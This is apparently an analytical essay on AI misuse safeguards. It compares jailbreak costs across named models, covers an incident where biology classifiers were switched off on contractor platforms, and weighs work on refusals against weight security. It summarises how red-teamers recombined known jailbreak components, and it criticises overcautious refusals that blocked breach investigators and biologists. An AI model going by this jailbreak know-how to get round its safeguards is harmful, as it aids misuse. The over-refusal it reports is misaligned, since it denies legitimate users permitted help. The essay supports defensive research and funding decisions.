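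### Ten minutes and seven hours

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

But getting past the safeguards had become much harder. The institute compared two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and use a publicly known attack that got answers about biological weapons from the older model, but needed more than seven hours and a new attack for the newer one. The institute expects a novice would take far longer.

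The institute doesn't name the two models, so some of this 40-fold difference may be due to different developers rather than different generations. In *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies 2025), a member of the institute's jailbreaking team says that among the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. He calls time a rough measure and says his team has become better at attacking as the defences have improved.

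Safeguards can be just as uneven within one model. Davies' team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological weapons and about ten minutes on other harmful subjects. Companies have spent most of their effort on biology, and subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block. Hacking is harder to block because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers. Strong biology classifiers do little to stop a ransomware gang, whereas protecting the weights keeps a thief from getting any of the model's abilities.

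More capable models aren't much harder to jailbreak. In a public competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute and Davies both attribute the progress mainly to companies' spending on safeguards. So even if ordinary training is enough to make models do what their developers intend, there is little reason to expect the next model to have robust refusals without separate work on safeguards.

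### The difference between developers

A July 2026 test by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, found an even wider gap. It ran the same attacks on four leading models and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak with its software. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives these results:

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Estimated cost of finding one |
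|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | Hundreds | $58, or $24 for hacking alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hundreds | Under $300 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and used software to recombine them. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, FAR.AI tried roughly 1,500 combinations and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. Some of the parts that worked were on public forums and in code repositories, where someone could find them in about 15 minutes.

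The $58 doesn't include the cost of building the software, so a novice starting without it would need more time, and perhaps more money. But FAR.AI assumed a low-effort attacker. For some models, expert guidance produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks.

FAR.AI counts a jailbreak as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in one field. Anthropic's contests required it to work on every question, so the results aren't directly comparable. FAR.AI also held back some attacks and says that passing its test doesn't certify a model as secure. The UK institute's record suggests that a team of specialists with enough time would jailbreak Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol too.

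The gap between the models is harder to dismiss, because FAR.AI tested all four under the same conditions. It says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack that other developers already defend against. Google and xAI, which develops Grok, could therefore fix most of these problems without new research, and may have fixed some since July.

Companies don't protect all their own models equally either. In February 2026, Anthropic was still selling Claude Sonnet 4 with lighter protections than Claude Opus 4.6 had, because it judged Sonnet 4 noticeably weaker at biology and chemistry.

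### Eleven months without the filters

Even a good classifier can't block misuse on platforms where it isn't running. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models without its biological classifiers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The classifiers had never covered the platforms where contractors chat with the models and rate the answers.

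The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It stopped the classifiers from blocking anything and the system from recording what they flagged. None of these conversations reached the people who review flagged ones, so they could not have noticed a problem.

Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic admits that many of those vendors couldn't have screened out even the less capable attackers it worries about. Most of the contractors could talk to the models about anything. Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming, where he would have been paid to ask a model dangerous questions to find its weaknesses.

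Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written:

1. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk.
2. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, which left 440.
3. All but 62 of those came from deliberate red-teaming.
4. Staff read all 62, and 30 of the other 378 chosen at random.

They found a few conversations that could have had both good and bad uses, but no clear misuse. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short.

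The review is reassuring about ordinary contractors, but less so about an attacker who took a red-teaming job. Staff read only about 8% of the flagged red-teaming conversations. If five of the 378 had belonged to such a person, the chance that a random 30 included none of them would be about:

(1 − 30 ÷ 378)⁵ ≈ 66%

An attacker like this is unlikely, and his conversations might have looked no different from his colleagues'. But he would have benefited most from the lack of filters, and the review was most likely to miss him.

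In February 2026, while the gap was still open, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping people make known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". It now says the rating should have been "low", because it hadn't considered the contractors' platforms. It also now thinks it more likely that it has similar problems it doesn't know about.

The jailbreak contests could not have revealed this gap, because they tested the classifiers and not whether every service was using them. Sharma and colleagues had run into a smaller version of the problem. A software error let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop, which made it seem that one participant had found a universal jailbreak. Companies can look for such errors by regularly sending test requests through every service that reaches a model. This ordinary engineering work would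 have mattered more during those eleven months than a better classifier.

### When defenders get refused

Safeguards can also block people who are trying to prevent harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, and Hugging Face's investigators wanted to use leading closed models to work out how. CBS News reports that the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged their requests as an attempt to build an exploit and blocked them. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

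The defenders lost time and possibly some quality when both mattered. An attacker could have made the same switch, so the refusals may have slowed the defenders without giving them any advantage. More than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, argued that month that open weights should not be banned because defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Better-targeted refusals or quick exemptions for known security teams would also meet that need.

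A low overall refusal rate can hide this kind of problem. Cunningham and colleagues' final system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in every million. Suppose 1,000 of the million come from biologists doing legitimate work, and that half of the refusals fall on them:

250 ÷ 1,000 = 25%

Most customers would never notice the classifier, but the biologists would find the model maddening to use.

Anthropic retrained its biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 after experts commented on what it should allow. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the new version blocks many fewer harmless requests. It still generally blocks requests about research that could be used to help or harm people, including some work on vaccines and dangerous viruses.

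Anthropic can exempt organisations from some of the classifiers after checking that they are legitimate, have basic security and have followed its rules in the past. This helps established laboratories more than students or small companies with no track record. Exempt accounts are also more attractive to thieves, so Anthropic has to keep monitoring those it exempts.

False refusals affect security as well as convenience. A company chooses how suspicious a conversation must look before the classifier blocks it, and a stricter setting stops more attackers but also wrongly blocks more customers. Research that makes the classifier more accurate lets the company use a stricter setting without wrongly blocking more customers. Cheaper classifiers also help, because they give developers that care less about misuse less reason to go without one.

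### Whom a higher price stops

An attacker who loses each jailbreak after two weeks needs 26 of them to use a model for a year. In the test of Anthropic's final design, people found one high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours of work. At that rate, he needs:

26 × 1,736 ≈ 45,000 hours

That is about 22 people working full time. But the person who found the vulnerability took only 30 hours. Someone that good every time would need:

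26 × 30 = 780 hours

That is less than five months' work for one person. The true figure probably lies between the two and depends on whether the attacker can hire an exceptional specialist. The attacker needs only one jailbreak if the developer never notices it.

A state or a rich criminal group could afford even the higher figure, so classifiers alone won't keep either away from a public model. Classifiers do force attackers to keep working, though.

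A small group with no specialist has a much harder time. It can copy published jailbreaks, but the best-defended developers already block many of those, and the group risks losing an account with each failed attempt. It may well give up or get caught before it finds something that works.

Even a delay gives people time to prepare, which the UK AI Security Institute calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer ends when attackers can get the same ability cheaply elsewhere, including from another company's closed model with weaker safeguards.

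The group can therefore choose the cheapest way into any model that is good enough for its plan. If Grok 4.5 was good enough in July 2026, the group could have got what it needed for about $58 and some borrowed expertise, and better refusals at Anthropic would not have raised that price.

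## Where an additional researcher reduces more risk

How much risk an additional researcher reduces depends on which attackers would give up because of the work. Even when a danger is serious, one more researcher may help little if other people are already working on it, or if the attackers have so much money that a slightly better safeguard makes no difference to them.

### Attackers with a budget

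An attacker who picks the cheapest route still has to be able to afford it. Suppose he can spend at most B, counting money, time and the risk of arrest. If a jailbreak costs J, stealing the weights costs T, and setting up an open-weight model that is good enough for the plan costs O, he goes ahead when:

min(J, T, O) ≤ B

A safeguard stops this attacker only if it pushes the cheapest route above B.

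This example has three attackers, with invented numbers, and assumes for now that no open-weight model is good enough for any of them. A small violent group has $100,000 and needs a few hundred answers. State A has $100 million and wants to use a publicly sold model heavily and in secret for a year. State B also has $100 million but wants a model that the developer has never released, so a jailbreak would not help it.

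Stealing the weights costs $5 million if weight security is weak and $1 billion if it is strong. Better refusals raise the cost of jailbreaking from $500 to $1 million for the group, and from $100,000 to $150 million for State A, which needs many jailbreaks and has to hide them. The table gives each attacker's cheapest route:

| Attacker | Both safeguards weak | Only weight security strong | Only refusals strong | Both strong |
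|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group | $500: attacks | $500: attacks | $1 million: gives up | $1 million: gives up |
| State A (public model) | $100,000: attacks | $100,000: attacks | $5 million: attacks | $150 million: gives up |
| State B (unreleased model) | $5 million: attacks | $1 billion: gives up | $5 million: attacks | $1 billion: gives up |

Refusals are enough to stop the small group, and weight security is enough to stop State B. State A gives up only if both are strong, because it can switch from one route to the other. Against an attacker like State A, work on either safeguard achieves little until the other is strong.

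State A's $150 million is far more than it would need to get past today's refusals. Judging by the contest on Anthropic's classifiers, finding enough jailbreaks for a year might take 45,000 hours, or $4.5 million at $100 an hour. For now, a state that is content with a public model can probably jailbreak it even if the weights are perfectly secure. Weight security matters most when a state wants something an account can't give it, such as an unreleased model or a copy it can retrain in private.

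Now suppose an open-weight model is good enough for the small group and State A, and that renting servers and removing its refusals costs $10,000. Both attackers can go ahead even if the closed model's safeguards are perfect, but State B still needs to steal the closed model's weights.

### Small improvements

Real groups have different budgets, so there is no single price that stops them all. Suppose their budgets run from $1,000 to $1 million, with a third of the groups in each tenfold range. If a researcher doubles the cost of a jailbreak within that range, the share of groups that can no longer afford one is:

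log₁₀ 2 ÷ 3 ≈ 10%

Doubling the cost of theft from $5 million to $10 million stops none of these groups, because none of them could afford $5 million. It doesn't stop State B either, which has a budget of $100 million. The cost would have to double five times, to $160 million, to exceed that budget.

All five doublings are necessary, so the last one should not get all the credit. But early work on weight security reduces misuse only if other people complete the remaining doublings, whereas a modest improvement in refusals can stop someone from misusing a model immediately. This favours work on refusals if the security work is likely to stall halfway.

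### What the work requires

Much of the work on refusals is machine learning, such as training classifiers, looking for jailbreaks and studying the internal activity that probes use to detect dangerous requests. An experienced interpretability researcher could start on probes almost immediately. Checking customers' identities and tracking down fake accounts take different skills.

Weight security covers a wider range of jobs:

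| Problem | People who can work on it |
|---|---|
| Recomputing answers to find hidden data, or limiting what answers reveal about the weights | Machine-learning researchers, with help from security and privacy specialists |
| Access rules, encryption keys and confidential computing | Security and infrastructure engineers |
| Tamper-resistant hardware | Chip designers and specialists in physical attacks |
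| Spies and bribed employees | Counter-intelligence and vetting staff |

A single project can need several of these groups. Gekker and colleagues divide the secure weight module, a proposed tamper-resistant device for running a model, into parts, including an interface that limits how much the model's answers reveal. The interface might return only the most likely tokens, add a carefully chosen amount of noise, or look for suspicious patterns of questions. Designers of devices that protect encryption keys can draw on decades of theory about which operations are safe, but no equivalent theory exists for running AI models, and machine-learning theorists could help develop one.

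The module also needs a chip that performs only the operations required to run a model and provides no way to copy the weights out. Its case has to withstand attack by a state with a laboratory, and leading firms estimate that such a case would take 18 months to four years to develop. Most alignment researchers could contribute little to the chip or the case.

Confidential computing has fewer unsolved scientific problems, but companies still struggle to use it in real services. They have to manage huge numbers of keys and investigate faults without looking inside the protected area. They also lack a common way to check that different makers' chips are genuine and working properly. Solving these problems is mostly a job for experienced engineers.

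### Would a good alignment researcher make a mediocre security engineer?

According to *AI security*, a 2026 career guide from 80,000 Hours, most people find it much easier to learn about AI than to become good at security. Security work requires the habit of looking for ways a system could fail, which takes time to develop. 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to learn this habit, so organisations need to hire people who already have it.

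Suppose an alignment researcher could do ten units of useful work a year on refusals but only two as a novice security engineer. Switching would be worthwhile only if:

value of a unit of weight security ÷ value of a unit of refusals > 10 ÷ 2 = 5

Someone could therefore think weight security is three times as valuable and still be right to work on refusals.

But the researcher could work on security without becoming a security engineer. Rinberg and colleagues' method for detecting stolen weights in a model's answers, for example, depends on knowing how language models choose their words. If the researcher could do eight units a year on a problem like that, each unit would need to be only 1.25 times as valuable as a unit of work on refusals.

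Some alignment researchers work on AI control, which means limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm. They design monitoring and permissions for AI agents, much as a security team does for employees. If ordinary training turned out to be enough, their current work would be less necessary, and they would have less to learn than most other alignment researchers before they could help protect weights.

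The objection also applies less to money than to people. A funder can stop paying for alignment research and hire a security engineer instead, if it can find one. In February 2018, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks, began looking for a full-time security expert to help the organisations it funded. It had still not found one when two of its staff, Zabel and Muehlhauser, described the search in 2019. Candidates told them it was a "seller's market". Good people could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere, and a job at a small charity would do less for their careers.

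Zabel and Muehlhauser therefore wanted people who already cared about catastrophic risks to learn security, perhaps at a large technology company or in government. One reader replied that the post had led them to apply for a six-month rotation as a security engineer at Google. Retraining is slower than hiring, but people who retrain because they care about these risks may be more willing to take an unusual job afterwards.

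### How many people already do this

Weight security has grown quickly from almost nothing. In 2019, Zabel and Muehlhauser estimated demand for about three to 15 security experts in work on catastrophic risks, mostly from AI. They expected demand for more than 25 within ten years and thought more than 75 was plausible. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said Anthropic's security team had a few dozen people in February 2024 and expected to double soon. In *Security*, Thiergart (2025) described a task force of about 40 people from across the industry working on SL5.

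After Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving in late 2025, Abbey Chaver, who works there, made a broader estimate in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*. She counts about 120 people who have done significant work on five neglected problems, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. This is her personal view, based on what she calls a relatively shallow investigation.

Fewer people work on protecting weights. Two of the five problems are about AI systems that act against their developers, and would matter much less if ordinary training were enough. Chaver lists 30 to 40 contributors for work such as implementing SL5, but only two to ten for a group of measures against misuse that includes customer checks and ways to stop people running stolen models at scale. Some of those measures belong on the refusals side of the comparison, so parts of that side are neglected too.

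There doesn't seem to be a similar count of people working on refusals. Chaver thinks red-teaming is already relatively well funded and has enough people. Anthropic attracted 405 participants to a single jailbreak contest, but that figure doesn't show how many people would spend a year designing a better defence.

Suppose 50 people work full time on weight security and 200 on refusals, and that each new person's contribution is inversely proportional to the size of the field. If the fields are equally important, a unit of work is then worth this much more in weight security:

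200 ÷ 50 = 4

That ratio easily justifies an alignment researcher's switch to the machine-learning side of weight security, which requires a ratio of 1.25, but not to ordinary security engineering, which requires more than five. An experienced security engineer has even more reason to work on protecting weights. The figure of 200 people working on refusals is a guess, though, and with 60 the ratio would fall to 1.2.

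Funding for the two fields is harder to compare because neither 80,000 Hours nor Chaver gives totals. Coefficient Giving offers grants for career changes, new organisations and training security engineers in AI risk. 80,000 Hours also lists ARIA and Longview Philanthropy as grantmakers.

### Ranking projects by cost-effectiveness

Gekker and colleagues tried to take crowding into account when they ranked security projects. Experts at a workshop rated each project's importance, and seven others estimated how much effort it would take. The researchers then counted existing efforts and calculated:

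cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

If three teams already work on a problem, the formula gives a fourth team a quarter of the credit. Some results for projects that could help protect weights are:

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for auditing AI companies' security | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for the toughest security tests | 18.00 | 1.27 |
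| Government background checks for AI company staff | 24.20 | 0.48 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |

Audit protocols come out nearly 90 times as cost-effective as confidential computing, although the experts thought them slightly less important. A small team can write a protocol, whereas confidential computing needs chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers to work together. However, an audit protocol won't stop a thief unless someone fixes the weaknesses auditors find.

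The scores are sensitive to individual opinions. The researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so an expert who changes a rating from 4 to 5 adds 90 points to the total. With at most 14 people rating each project, that raises the average by at least:

90 ÷ 14 ≈ 6.4 points

The ten most important projects scored between 35.20 and 46.89, so two such changes could move the last of them to first place. The formula also counts a project as equally crowded whether a large or a small team is working on it, and the researchers could count only efforts they knew about. Three of the authors work for Irregular, whose business is close to the top two projects in the table, though independent reviewers checked whether this had influenced the recommendations.

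None of the 18 priorities in the final agenda is about making models refuse, so the ranking can help someone choose a project within weight security but not choose between the two fields.

### What companies will pay for

Companies already pay for a good deal of security because they have a commercial interest in protecting their models. Gekker and colleagues think AI companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money. They think SL5 would take at least five years and need active help from national security agencies.

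Private funding falls short partly because a theft also harms people who have no stake in the company. Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 would cost a company $5 billion and prevent a theft that would cost it $2 billion and everyone else $10 billion. SL5 would be worth $12 billion to the world, but the company would lose $3 billion by paying for it. If the government contributed a little more than $3 billion, both the company and the public would benefit.

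An extra researcher adds little by helping a leading company do what it was about to pay for anyway. Research towards SL5 is more likely to go undone. On the refusals side, if a company's model is as cheap to jailbreak as Grok 4.5 was, the company mostly needs a reason to use existing defences. Researchers can still help by making those defences cheaper, or by publishing tests that embarrass companies whose models do badly.

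### What governments can add

Governments can share the cost of security directly or buy AI services only from companies that meet a security standard. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 task force, suggests offering well-secured companies cheaper electricity or exemptions from building regulations. These might appeal to companies that need to build data centres quickly.

Governments can also offer things that companies can't buy, such as tests by state hackers and classified warnings. Gekker and colleagues suggest that the US Department of Energy, whose laboratories already protect nuclear secrets, could provide secure computing facilities too.

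Another way to protect weights is to punish theft. The experts in Gekker and colleagues' study rated a national strategy for deterring theft and sabotage as the most important project of all. In the model of attackers with budgets, the threat of sanctions raises the cost of theft:

T = cost of the operation + chance of being caught × cost of the punishment

Suppose theft costs State B $5 million, the punishment would cost it $500 million, and there is a 30% chance that the victim's government finds out who did it:

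$5 million + 0.3 × $500 million = $155 million

This is more than State B's $100 million budget, so State B gives up even though the company's defences haven't changed. If the chance of being caught is only 10%, the total is $55 million and State B goes ahead. Deterrence therefore works better if companies can detect thefts, which is another reason to work on monitoring. The United States usually works out who was behind a major cyber attack but finds it harder to prove this in public, so it would have to decide when to act on evidence it can't make public.

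Government help has drawbacks. Thiergart thinks US security clearances take too long for AI companies and that the usual rules for limiting who knows which secrets would slow research too much. Many of the companies' technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote, secure site. Ladish points out that foreign hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI, and that the government struggles to match technology companies' pay. He favours a partnership between companies and government but worries about giving a government sole control of such a powerful technology.

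It is also unclear whether a partnership could reach SL5 soon enough. Thiergart's task force hoped to make SL5 possible for US companies by May 2028, though this was a goal, not a forecast. In July 2026, Gekker and colleagues estimated that it would take at least five years, which means mid-2031 or later. The task force also had not settled whether a company could still serve a model to customers at SL5.

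### Working from outside a company

Refusals are easier than weight security to study from outside an AI company. Anyone with an account can test a public model, which is how FAR.AI found such large differences between developers. Researchers can also build and test classifiers on open-weight models. But outsiders can't search a company's real traffic for attackers or measure how often its classifier would block ordinary customers, so a defence that looks good in a university laboratory may refuse too many harmless requests to be practical.

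Outsiders can't inspect a company's servers or see who has access to the weights, but they can still develop some methods. Brown and colleagues used models that anyone can download to study how far a thief could compress weights, and Rinberg and colleagues used such models to test their detection method. Outsiders can also write standards, design hardware and advise governments.

Such work sometimes changes what companies do. Chaver notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all used RAND's work on protecting weights in their safety policies. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, promoted checking where AI chips are located. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature.

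Chaver thinks there are too few organisations between the people who propose an idea and the companies that might use it. Security teams inside AI companies are busy with urgent problems, and often nobody outside those companies is building and testing what they will need in a few years. A nonprofit could develop technology for everyone to use, a consultancy could build prototypes, or a start-up could sell a finished product. A start-up has the strongest reason to make something companies want, but it may not find many customers willing to pay for SL5 yet.

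The main risk for all of these organisations is that their work won't be useful to AI companies. Thiergart advises outsiders to work on what the companies' security leads say they need, and encourages people who can join a company's security team to do so. Before paying for a new method, a funder could ask one of those leads whether the company would use it and what would stop it. If the company needs a prototype first, a grant can help. If the company won't accept slower research or higher costs, the funder might do more by supporting people who can persuade governments to require the method or help pay for it.

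80,000 Hours says experienced security engineers can start applying for jobs now, and that shortages are worst in infrastructure security, verification and hardware. Even nonprofits can often match the pay of other security jobs, though new staff may get little feedback from colleagues who know less about security. Chaver recommends Heron, an organisation that advises people on security careers. A machine-learning researcher who works on refusals could spend a few months testing a weight-protection method on an open-weight model before deciding whether to leave that work.
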